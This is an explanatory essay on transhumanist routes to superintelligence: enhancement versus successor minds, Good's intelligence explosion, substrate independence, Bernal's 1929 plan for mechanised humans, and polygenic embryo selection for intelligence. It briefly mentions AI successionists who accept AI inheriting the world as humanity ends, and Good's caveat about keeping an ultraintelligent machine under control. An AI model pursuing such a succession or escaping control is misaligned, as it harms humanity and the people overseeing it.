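# Enhancing humans or building successor minds: two transhumanist routes to superintelligence

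## What transhumanists mean by enhancement, successors and expansion

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Its advocates hope for longer lives, better health and greater intelligence, and some hope for minds far beyond any human one. They have proposed creating such minds either by enhancing people until they exceed human limits or by building new minds that were never human. Many transhumanists also want intelligence to eventually spread through the matter of the universe.

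Transhumanism takes its name from Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO. Both the idea and the word are older. The physicist J. D. Bernal published a plan for mechanised humans in 1929, and a French engineer, Jean Coutrot, used the word in 1937 for a scheme to unite rival humanisms. The historian Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces Huxley's use of the word to a private note of 11 February 1951 and a public lecture that April. Several writers, including John Kennedy Philip in *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism*, wrongly date it to 1957, when Huxley published the short essay that made the word popular.

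Huxley's *Transhumanism* describes the universe as becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. He argues that humanity now directs evolution on Earth, whether it wants to or not, and that its task is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The means he proposes seem modest today: better education, more beautiful towns, a check on population growth and techniques for spiritual development. The essay includes no thinking machines or altered genes. Elsewhere Huxley went further. He expected eugenics to become part of the religion of the future, as Dunér documents, and in 1936 he complained that "vague but powerful feelings" kept people from practising artificial insemination.

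The present movement took shape some decades later, largely without Huxley. The philosopher Max More reports in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the movement had coined the word for itself years before Huxley's usage came to light. More's own 1990 definition refers to continuing and accelerating "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form" through science and technology. The Transhumanist FAQ, a collective statement from 2003 that he also quotes, focuses more narrowly on improving the human condition by ending ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities.

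These definitions differ more than More allows. The FAQ is about human beings and what might be done for them. "Intelligent life" is a wider category, and a machine with no human ancestor could carry its evolution forward. More also holds that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance", which is hard to reconcile with Huxley's idea of man remaining man. So the disagreement between enhancing people and building successors was already present in the movement's founding statements.

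A posthuman is a being with at least one basic capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. The capacity need not be intellectual, so someone with an ordinary mind who stayed healthy for a thousand years would qualify. Philip calls someone on the way to becoming posthuman a transhuman. Superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) suggests that "greatly" could mean at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Philip uses the word "superintelligence" only for AI, but a mind could meet this definition without running on a computer.

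### The two routes

The enhancement route reaches superintelligence by changing existing people or their children. David Pearce (2012) describes a possible first step in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines an adult who makes the same change to himself, then edits a gene that governs pain to offset the side effect, and has to keep the two changes in balance. These edits are very far from producing superintelligence, but they show the route's pattern, in which a particular person starts with a human brain and alters it.

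On the successor route, people build minds that did not begin as people. Programmers might write a learning algorithm, train it on enough data and experience, and produce a system that is better than they are at every part of their work, including writing learning algorithms.

The plainest difference between the routes is how a mind began, which does not always match what it is made of. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The result is software, but it belongs to the enhancement route because it began as a particular person. Pearce expects the line between biological and artificial minds to blur as people take more computing into their bodies.

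A new mind's origin does not settle whether it keeps human values. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that an enhanced person would stay attached to the human concerns they were born with. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and that once it has become great enough it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be. He also doubted that all human values are worth keeping, since evolution taught people to see competition as deadly, and a creature built from scratch might be gentler. Pearce goes further and calls the preservation of human nature in its present form the biggest underlying threat to sentient life. Enhancement therefore has its own version of the successor route's alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

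Transhumanists also consider what would happen to people who remain unaltered. Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration, in which humans become superintelligent too. He prefers integration, but that does not help people who decline it. The best Vinge could hope for unaltered humans was benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Either route can end with no unaltered humans at all. AI successionists openly accept that outcome, holding that AI should inherit the world even if humanity then ends. Pearce, who wants biological descendants, also expects "archaic humans" to disappear, in the way that small children disappear by growing up.

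### Good's intelligence explosion

Both routes owe much of their appeal to an argument that improvement, once it starts, may feed itself. The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set it out in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
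3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but Chalmers leaves it out. Good also thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and he put the odds of its arrival within the twentieth century at better than even. It did not arrive by then, but his guess that it would probably incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry looks much more accurate today.

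The argument depends mostly on the step from 3 to 4, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But returns could diminish. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of only 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. Even if that series continued for ever, the total gain would be about 21 per cent, which would make a more intelligent machine but not an intelligence explosion. Which case is right is an empirical question, because it depends on how hard it is to improve a mind that is already very good.

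Critics can also object that intelligence may have a ceiling, or that more intelligent systems may not reliably be better designers. Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers answers them by replacing intelligence with any capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more of it. Programming ability is a fair candidate. Other capacities then grow only insofar as they correlate with that one, and he finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness. He also adds "absent defeaters" to the conclusion, since a war could interrupt the sequence or the designers could decide to stop.

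Good's argument about machines applies to any kind of mind. If designing minds is an intellectual activity, then any mind that far surpasses people can design better minds, or a better version of itself. Chalmers accordingly allows that enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion, with each improved person finding improvements that the previous one could not. But he doubts they could complete it, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose further limits. He therefore expects enhancement with a biological core to be "at best a first stage".

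Pearce concedes part of this. He expects the process to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years if improvements come only through the genes of each new generation. In his faster version, adults edit their own genomes with the help of narrow AI, repeatedly within one lifetime. He admits, however, that controlled trials of such edits in long-lived humans would take decades, and he expects biohackers to go ahead without them. Finding out whether the last change worked is the slowest step for people, so it limits the speed of the whole feedback loop.

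An intelligence explosion requires a method that its own products can improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Uploading alone is not extendible, because emulating a brain more accurately gives a better copy with the same intelligence. Emulated people might still speed up progress by running on faster hardware or by working out how to modify themselves.

### Substrate independence

Uploading is of little use to the person uploaded unless the upload has a mind. Transhumanists who think it could have one appeal to substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on the pattern of its processes and not on the material that carries them out. According to More, most transhumanists accept some form of this claim because they are functionalists. Functionalists think that a belief or desire is defined by what causes it and what it causes, so anything with a state that plays the same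 causal role has that belief or desire. More distinguishes this view from belief in a soul, because he holds that a mind must always run on something physical, though not on any particular kind of thing.

Uploading and conscious AI both depend on substrate independence, since in each case a computer does what neurons do in us. If consciousness requires living tissue, then an upload is a convincing imitation of someone who has died, and an AI has no experiences, however well it talks. Gene editing doesn't carry this risk. Uploading also has a problem that AI does not, because even a conscious upload might be a new person with the old one's memories. Surviving the procedure therefore requires substrate independence and may require more.

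Chalmers defends the claim with a thought experiment in which a patient's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour doesn't change, and she goes on reporting that she is conscious. Her consciousness must either vanish suddenly at one replacement, fade gradually, or stay. It would be very odd for consciousness to depend on a single neuron, and Chalmers also finds fading implausible, so he concludes that her consciousness stays. The argument has force, but it rests on a judgement about what is plausible. No observation could support that judgement, because the patient behaves the same way in all three cases.

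The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that emulating a brain need not produce a mind. Not all transhumanists agree with More either. Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, calls digital computers zombies and therefore wants successors with organic brains. These objections don't affect the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. A machine that could outthink everyone would transform the world even if it felt nothing.

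### Expansion, and what would make it good

Many transhumanists want intelligence to spread beyond Earth and use more and more of the universe's matter to support minds. In the most ambitious version of this goal, nearly all reachable matter becomes computronium, which is matter arranged to do as much computing as physics allows.

More's principle of growing "in healthy directions without bound" points towards expansion, and he counts space colonisation among the usual transhumanist hopes. Advocates can easily confuse two justifications for expansion. One is that intelligence is good in itself, so a universe with more of it is better. The other is that good lives are good, so more of them are better. A superintelligence that filled the galaxy but felt nothing could be a great success on the first justification, but it would be worth nothing on the second, because it would contain no lives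 that go well for anyone. These judgments would be reversed for a galaxy full of contented people of average ability.

Population ethicists disagree about whether creating more good lives makes an outcome better. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so extra happy lives add value. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose a settlement of ten people, each with a well-being of 8, can either stay as it is or found a colony. Founding the colony would lower each settler's well-being by one unit and bring into existence 1,000 new people with a well-being of 5 each. Total well-being would rise from 80 to 5,070 (70 for the settlers plus 5,000 for the new people).

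Someone who holds the total view would found the colony. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would refuse, because the ten founders would be worse off and, without the colony, the thousand would never have existed to miss anything. If the founders lost nothing, the person-affecting view would give no reason for or against the colony. Huxley wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity", but he was thinking of overpopulation on Earth, not of settling other galaxies.

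The same ten people could instead enhance themselves, say from 8 to 12 each. Both views count that as an improvement, but on the total view the result is only 120, a small fraction of the colony's total.

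## Bernal's 1929 plan for mechanised humans

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, J. D. Bernal (1929) wanted to enhance people and spread them through space. Surgeons would turn them into brains served by machinery, and many would leave Earth in this form. Bernal was an Irish crystallographer in his late twenties and a committed Marxist. The enemies in his title are the physical world, the body and human psychology, which he thought the hardest to deal with. He first considered progress against each one separately, assuming people otherwise stayed as they were, and then asked how the changes would affect one another.

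In *Worldly Devils*, the historian Patrick McCray (2015) quotes the headline that London's *Daily Herald* gave the book, "NO MORE SEX!" The headline was a little unfair, since Bernal allowed everyone at least sixty years of ordinary life, including sex, before the operation.

### Why Bernal preferred surgery to breeding

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already proposed changing humanity through heredity. In his 1923 lecture *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, he imagines an undergraduate 150 years later writing an essay on the history of biology. In the essay, scientists produce the first child by ectogenesis, the growth of an embryo outside the womb, in 1951. Eventually women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of Britain's children. One ovary can supply eggs for twenty years, so a small number of selected men and women become the parents of the whole next generation. The student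 reports startling gains in each generation, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. Haldane also thought living individuals might be improved through their glands or with drugs, but he considered selection the more obvious method for a Darwinian.

Bernal had no moral objection to altering human heredity. He thought that eugenics and good medicine could give people all the health and beauty the species allows, and that altering the hereditary material might produce as much variety as breeders have produced in dogs and goldfish, or perhaps even new species. But altering it would be slow, and the results would still be limited by flesh and blood. Biologists would also need surgery to reach the hereditary material. Bernal therefore preferred to operate directly on the body, though future people would still begin life in Haldane's ectogenetic factory.

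Bernal saw surgery as continuing the very old practice of adding foreign objects to the body. An ape-like ancestor did this temporarily when it picked up a stone, and clothes and spectacles are more lasting additions. He thought the decisive step would be to put such objects inside living tissue. He also thought that most of the body was wasted on people who worked with their minds, and he called a civilised worker's limbs "mere parasites" that took nine-tenths of the energy in his food.

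### From ordinary life to a brain in a cylinder

Bernal's first patient is an eminent physiologist with a broken neck or a worn-out body, who must give up either his body or his life. Bernal argues that a brain supplied with fresh blood is still alive and thinking, and says experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive this way. A brain with no contact with the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons would connect its nerves to electrical apparatus, as they now do on a much smaller scale with implants. Bernal calls the account a fable because surgery and biochemistry were too young for exact predictions.

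If the first patients found their new existence tolerable, the operation might become the normal end of ordinary life. People would spend 60 to 120 years in what Bernal calls a larval state, free for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then rebuild them. He compares this process to an insect's chrysalis stage and expects it to be rather unpleasant. The patient would emerge as a short, rigid cylinder and would have to learn to use new senses and limbs.

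Inside the cylinder the brain would float in fluid, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system connected outside. The eyes would look into an optical box and switch between periscopes, telescopes and microscopes. Jointed appendages like a crustacean's would range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers. Other sensors and limbs would work at great distances, and people would borrow them from a common stock. A brain might last 300 years, or perhaps 1,000, but would eventually die.

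In *new man*, signed CRS, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Bernal's case for this creature balderdash. He argues that an unaltered person could operate the same remote instruments, an objection Bernal himself raises. The brain in the cylinder is the same one the patient had before, so it is unclear why it should think any better. Shalizi expects it to think worse, and most likely go insane, because brain and body evolved together and a fever disturbs both.

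Bernal replies that a transformed man might at first perform worse than a healthy one but would "still be better off than a dead man". This is a good reason for the physiologist with the broken neck to accept the change, provided that life in the cylinder is bearable, but a much weaker one for a healthy sixty-year-old. Bernal adds that the unaltered body must sooner or later limit human development, but he doesn't say when, and removing the body would leave the brain's limits in place.

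Bernal largely agrees with his critic about the risk to sanity. He accepts that nobody will be able to predict the psychological effects of the first operations, and he expects people to go ahead without considering them. The effects might "wreck the whole organism" or greatly increase its mental grasp. He gives no reason to think the good result is more likely.

### Linked brains and synthetic cells

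The larger gain in intelligence would come from joining brains. Bernal reasons that if surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can use the device to connect that nerve to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or radio. People would do this at first to think together more efficiently. The connections would gradually become permanent, until two or more brains worked as a single organism, or compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality because its cells would be more densely connected to one another than to those of other brains. Linking brains does not obviously require a cylinder, since surgeons could in principle link two people who still had their bodies.

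Bernal thought a compound mind could live indefinitely. New brains would join as old ones failed, and the old ones would pass on their memories and feelings before they died. Changes that take geological ages could look like movement to such a mind, and its members would divide their labour, with some looking after the rest. Compound minds are the nearest thing in the book to superintelligence. It is less clear whether the physiologist survives in one. Bernal says each brain will feel itself part of the whole more deeply than any religious fanatic does, but that feeling doesn't guarantee the physiologist's survival.

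In the last stage, people would learn to manufacture living material, use it for memory and reflexes, and then replace the brain's own cells. Bernal states without argument that this would not interrupt consciousness, and he does not address whether the same person would remain. Humanity's biological inheritance would survive as a relic at most, and a new form of life would take over, keeping "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

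By this point enhancement has produced a successor to humanity, although nobody set out to build one. Bernal rules out letting artificial life evolve freely, except in experiments, so every mind in his plan descends from minds that began as people. Yet the plan ends with no human bodies, no human brain tissue and no fully separate individuals. Succession arguably comes for an individual with the compound mind, which outlives all its members, and it is complete for the species when the last organic cells are gone.

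It is hard to tell what the surviving "spirit" would be. Bernal expects sexual instincts to change beyond recognition and the ego to weaken. He thinks minds would call up feelings deliberately to suit the task, and would probably have discovered that happiness is not the purpose of life. Little remains except curiosity and a willingness to take risks, and he does call daring and experiment the essential quality of life. A scientist might recognise himself in such a successor, but someone who cares most about family or friendship has less reason to.

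### Why mechanised minds suit space

Bernal wanted people to leave Earth mainly to use more of the sun's energy, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of it. He proposed hollow globes some ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids or the rings of Saturn, each with 20,000 or 30,000 inhabitants. Sunlight would pass through a transparent shell to a network of chlorophyll-like fluid, or an electrical equivalent, that captured its energy. The inhabitants would float inside, perhaps with short wings.

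Bernal estimated that an interior eight miles across would hold as much effective space as a countryside 150 miles square with fifty feet of air above the ground. His estimate is about right, since the interior's volume of roughly 268 cubic miles would make about 28,000 square miles of fifty-foot layers, compared with 22,500 square miles of countryside. Each inhabitant would have around a square mile.

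Colonists would build new globes beside the existing ones. As the globes multiplied, their colonies would compete for sunlight and raw material, until one set out for another star on a voyage of hundreds or thousands of years. Bernal expected people eventually to turn stars into efficient heat engines to prolong the life of the universe enormously, within whatever limits physics sets.

Bernal concedes that life in the globes would be very dull for people as they are now, but he expects people to have changed by then. He notes that scientists already care more about their work and colleagues than about their neighbourhood. Mechanised people would suit space even better, because they would need so little oxygen and food that they could do without the sealed interior. Bernal also thinks that only space has enough room for compound minds whose sense of the present might cover centuries. A mind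 with no organic parts would be safer still in the cold and emptiness, so living in space would in turn encourage people to replace their remaining tissue.

The surgery and the space settlements therefore help to justify each other. If the surgery failed, the globes would be small, isolated towns where few people would choose to live. Mechanised humans would have to share Earth with everyone else if nobody settled space.

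### The divided species and the human zoo

Bernal expected only a minority to change, noting that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He argued that earlier aristocracies never became a separate species because they differed only superficially from other people, who could overthrow or imitate them. Scientists who had altered their bodies would be much harder to imitate. He supposed that they and those who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, would change and leave the rest alone, avoiding the struggle that compulsion would cause. Given peace and plenty, the majority might hardly object, and by the time the changes frightened them, it would be too late to act.

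Bernal also describes what holds the species together. Research needs more and more technical workers, and it must recruit talent from every class because nobody can tell which infant will become a genius. Scientists are also emotionally conservative. They resemble their neighbours in everything except their work, and the idea that they were abandoning most of mankind would shock them. Bernal thought these ties were still the stronger force in 1929, but he expected them to weaken as scientific institutions gained money and independence, especially in a future Soviet state where those institutions gradually became the government.

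Bernal writes that if one world did not have room for both mechanised and unaltered humans, the mechanised humans, being better organised, would have to reduce the others' numbers in self-defence. He thinks space offers "a very convenient solution", because unaltered humans could keep Earth. The planet might then become a "human zoo", managed so intelligently that its inhabitants never realised they were being observed and experimented on. He thinks this should please both sides.

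The physicist Freeman Dyson viewed the split more favourably in a 1972 lecture, whose text Michael McNeil later posted online. Dyson credits Bernal with seeing that the species could divide without intolerable strife if it dispersed through space. Distance would reduce competition for land and materials, but it wouldn't stop the altered humans from managing the people they had left behind. Bernal expected scientific rulers to be able to maintain "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

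Bernal gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of happening. He based this estimate on his account of social forces, not on a calculation. If the plan needs four independent developments (brains that survive in cylinders, linked minds, synthetic brain cells and space colonies), each would have to be about 84 per cent likely for all four to have even odds. Success in one might make the others more likely, and "something like it" leaves room for partial success, but the estimate still looks high. Bernal warned that desires are "the most delusive guides" in prediction, and a scientist might well desire a future in which scientists inherit the universe. In a foreword of November 1968, he wrote that the book still seemed valid to him but that its closing chapters, which contain the odds and the zoo, needed the most alteration.

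### Whether changing desires can justify the first step

Bernal admits that he himself felt distaste when he imagined the bodily changes. He also grants that by present standards the whole programme must seem "a very pointless occupation". He answers that those standards won't last. An educated Athenian might not have thought modern civilisation a worthy result of his efforts either. Bernal argues that we pursue the near future we want, that reaching it changes us, and that "becoming different we desire something new".

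Haldane observed that biological inventions tend to begin as perversions and end as rituals. His example is milking a cow, which would disgust anyone who had never heard of it. Disgust is therefore poor evidence against Bernal's cylinder, though Haldane's observation doesn't give anyone a reason to want one.

In December 1929, a New Zealand newspaper, the *Taranaki Daily News*, reviewed Bernal's book under the title *The Man of the Future*. It objected that Bernal could overcome the repulsiveness of his picture only by assuming that future people would increasingly desire it, and asked whether people wanted it now.

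Bernal's answer is plausible as a prediction. A series of changes can lead somewhere that nobody wanted at the start, as long as the people alive at each step want the next one. But the answer is incomplete as a justification, because the desires it relies on do not exist until after the change. It would also justify too much, since the contented inhabitants of the human zoo would approve of their lives, and so would people in a future that Bernal hoped to avoid, in which humanity settles permanently into eating, dancing and love-making. He believes that a sound, intellectual humanity would never be satisfied with that and would need to transform the universe, but he already holds this value in 1929, and the appeal to later desires does not support it.

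A defender could compare Bernal's operation to education, which changes what children want and which nobody thinks wrong for that reason. The two differ because a child will grow into an adult with new desires whatever the parents do, while a healthy adult can refuse the operation, and anyone who accepts it cannot go back.

A desire that the patient already has could justify the first step. The physiologist with the broken neck wants to go on thinking, which gives him a reason to accept the cylinder if a bearable life is likely. That reason does not extend to healthy people, or to joining a compound mind. Bernal ends the book by asking whether people who have foreseen this future will turn away from it, or whether knowing their own powers will be enough to change what they want.

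## Selecting and editing embryos for intelligence

Bernal thought changing human heredity would be too slow and too limited. Other transhumanists have been more interested, and companies already sell one version, embryo selection. A couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, then have the highest-ranked one implanted. Unlike the breeding that Haldane imagined, embryo selection lets each couple choose among their own possible children.

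Two more powerful methods are not yet available for this purpose. In repeated selection, scientists would breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory, using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Scientists have grown eggs this way in mice, but in March 2026 City News Service's *Super babies?* still described lab-grown human eggs as being at the frontier of biotechnology. Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. No one has reported using the technique to raise a child's intelligence.

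### How a company ranks embryos

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, almost all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by its estimated effect. Yujing Lin, a doctoral student at King's College London, reports in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (2026) that such scores can explain up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes.

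To score embryos, a clinic takes a few cells from each one and a laboratory reads their DNA. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Nobody alters any genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

A score may predict less well among siblings than among unrelated people. For example, parents with a certain variant might read to their children more, and the reading, not the variant, might help the children do well on tests. Because the children often inherit the variant, it predicts test results across families. But it doesn't help a couple choose between two of their embryos, since they would read to either child just as much. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that scores predict well partly because they detect ancestry, which siblings also share. The best available check is therefore to compare siblings and measure how much better the higher-scoring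 one does.

### The expected gain from ten embryos

The average benefit of choosing the top embryo over a random one follows a short formula:

expected gain = expected best of *n* draws × spread of predicted scores among sibling embryos

The spread is a standard deviation, measured in IQ points. If predicted scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of five embryos averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten 1.54 and the highest of a hundred 2.51. Going from ten embryos to a hundred therefore raises the gain by only about 63 per cent.

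*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known forecast. It assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, so selecting the best of ten would gain about 11.5 points on average (7.5 × 1.54). A blog post on this work, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), describes this gain as the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

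Whether a standard deviation of 7.5 points among sibling embryos is realistic depends on the predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, so if a predictor explains a tenth of the variance, its predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points, among unrelated people. Roughly half the genetic variance lies within families. If the predictor is equally accurate there, the standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √(0.10/2), or about 3.4 points, and selecting the best of ten embryos gains about 5 points. A standard deviation of 7.5 among siblings would require a predictor that explains half of all the variance in IQ. No current predictor comes close to that, but Shulman and Bostrom were writing about what genetics might make possible over several decades.

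### Independent estimates and company claims

The first careful estimate based on real data was much lower. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and applied the polygenic scores then available. They found that choosing the top-scoring of five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average.

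The researchers also looked at 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the top genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of these families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The families had about ten children each, so random guesses would have found the tallest child in about three. The score clearly did better than chance, but parents relying on it would often have been disappointed, and scores for intelligence were less accurate than scores for height.

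Predictors have improved since then, but independent researchers still expect only modest gains from selection. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates that published scores explain 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and that such scores could explain at most 14 per cent. At that ceiling, selecting from ten embryos would yield a gain of about 6 IQ points.

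The strongest sibling evidence comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests. In its preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, the score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people. It kept about 88 per cent of its predictive strength when researchers compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* notes that earlier work had found much larger losses for cognitive traits. Herasight used the right kind of test, but it has not released its algorithm, and an *Editor's Note* to the published version says that nobody can independently verify the reported variance figures without it.

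Nucleus Genomics, a competitor, made a larger claim in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertised a difference of 14 IQ points among ten embryos, which is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Parents who didn't screen would implant an embryo without knowing its score, so the relevant gain is half that, about 7 points. The company also acknowledges this in its white paper.

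The table below applies the formula to each estimate. The percentages for Karavani and for Shulman and Bostrom are back-calculated from their results and assumptions.

| Estimate | Status | Variance explained | Gain, best of five | Gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | Independent | about 4% | 2.5 | about 3 |
| Gusev, published scores | Independent | 4.9% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
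| Gusev, ceiling | Independent | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight | Company | 12.6% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Nucleus | Company | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Nucleus's arithmetic is therefore sound, but its 19 per cent figure is open to doubt. The company tested its score on siblings, then adjusted the result upwards because the Biobank's reasoning test measures intelligence unreliably. Some adjustment is reasonable, since parents care about their child's ability rather than one test result. But the estimated gain then depends on how unreliable the test is, and on a score that the company built and tested itself.

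The company has been less careful in its advertising than in its white paper. In 2025 it put up banners in the New York subway reading "IQ is 50% genetic". Even if genes account for half the differences in IQ, a score that captures only part of their effect must predict less than half. A week before the September announcement, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening.

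Even if selection raises intelligence on average, the result for any one child would still depend heavily on chance. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10 points and Nucleus's figures are right, a child chosen from ten embryos would on average be 7 points above the family mean, but would have roughly a one in five chance of ending up below it. Carmi Lab lists other limits and risks. Older women produce fewer viable embryos, and the scores are considerably less accurate for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for health will get a smaller gain in intelligence, and selecting for intelligence may slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia, which are genetically correlated with it.

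### Repeated selection and editing

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought much larger changes would be possible if scientists could repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. In their procedure, known as iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would:

1. score a group of embryos and keep the best;
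2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm within six months or less;
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos;
4. repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

If every round added the full 11.5 points, five rounds would add about 57 points in two and a half years. With a score as good as Herasight's, five rounds would add about 29. Both totals are too high, because each round of selection reduces the genetic variation available to the next.

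The procedure would also weaken the genetic link between parents and children. Shulman and Bostrom point out that breeding from a few embryos causes inbreeding, so laboratories would need many donors or would have to use some of the selection to remove harmful genes. With many donors, the final child would be only distantly related to any of them. Couples who want a child of their own may not want this, even if they would happily choose among ten ordinary embryos.

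The intermediate generations would also never be born. Animal breeders can check whether one generation is healthy before breeding the next, but in iterated selection an error in the score could build up over five rounds before the first child was old enough to take a test.

Editing avoids the need for many embryos, but each variant has only a small effect. *Embryo editing*, which uses data from 2015, gives an effect of about half an IQ point for the largest single variant in one study. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would need about thirty successful edits, and most variants have smaller effects. Editors would also need to know which variants cause the difference, because association studies often identify a variant that is only near the causal one. Such a marker can be used to rank embryos, but changing it would do nothing. A gene that affects intelligence may also affect other traits,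 as with the pain-sensitive mice that Pearce describes.

### Why these gains are not superintelligence

An extra 11.5 IQ points would move an average child above about 78 per cent of the population. That could matter a lot to the child, but a superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best human minds. Hundreds of thousands of living people are expected to have IQs above 160, four standard deviations above the mean, and none of them is a superintelligence.

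The effect on society could be larger than the effect on any one person. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, the share of people above 145 would increase roughly fourfold. Having more exceptionally able scientists might speed up research, including research into better enhancement. But nearly everyone would have to use IVF, and the effect would take a generation because the children would have to grow up first.

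Iterated selection is the only one of these selection methods that could plausibly go beyond the human range. *New Paper* (2013), from the research institute MIRI, where Shulman had worked, suggested that it might be the only kind of intelligence amplification besides whole brain emulation strong enough to change humanity's chances of building safe AI. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

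This rests on a long extrapolation. Researchers estimate the effects of genetic variants in people with ordinary combinations of them, and in that range the effects roughly add up. They may not keep adding up in someone with thousands more favourable variants than any human has ever had. IQ also measures a person's position relative to other people, so it isn't clear what a score of 250 would mean. We can't determine from existing data whether such a person would be far better than Einstein at physics or would have reached some limit set by the size of the skull.

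### The reversal test

Transhumanists usually think that a safe way to make people more intelligent would obviously be good. Many people disagree, and Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that some of this opposition is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They propose a way to check:

1. Someone thinks that raising a quantity, such as intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
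2. Ask whether lowering it would be good instead.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it.
4. Few levels can have this property, so they need to explain why ours is one of them. If they can't, they are probably biased.

Opponents could pass the test by arguing that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence, as it may have done for the size of the heart. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution favoured having descendants rather than living well, and that large heads are less dangerous at birth now that women can have caesareans. Opponents could also point to the disruption of changing over. This seems enough to justify leaving everyone's height alone, since doors and clothes would no longer fit, but redesigning schools for cleverer children seems minor compared with a permanent benefit.

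A second version of the test deals with such drawbacks. In this scenario, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add more of the chemical to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the same increase would be good even if the chemical had never been in the water.

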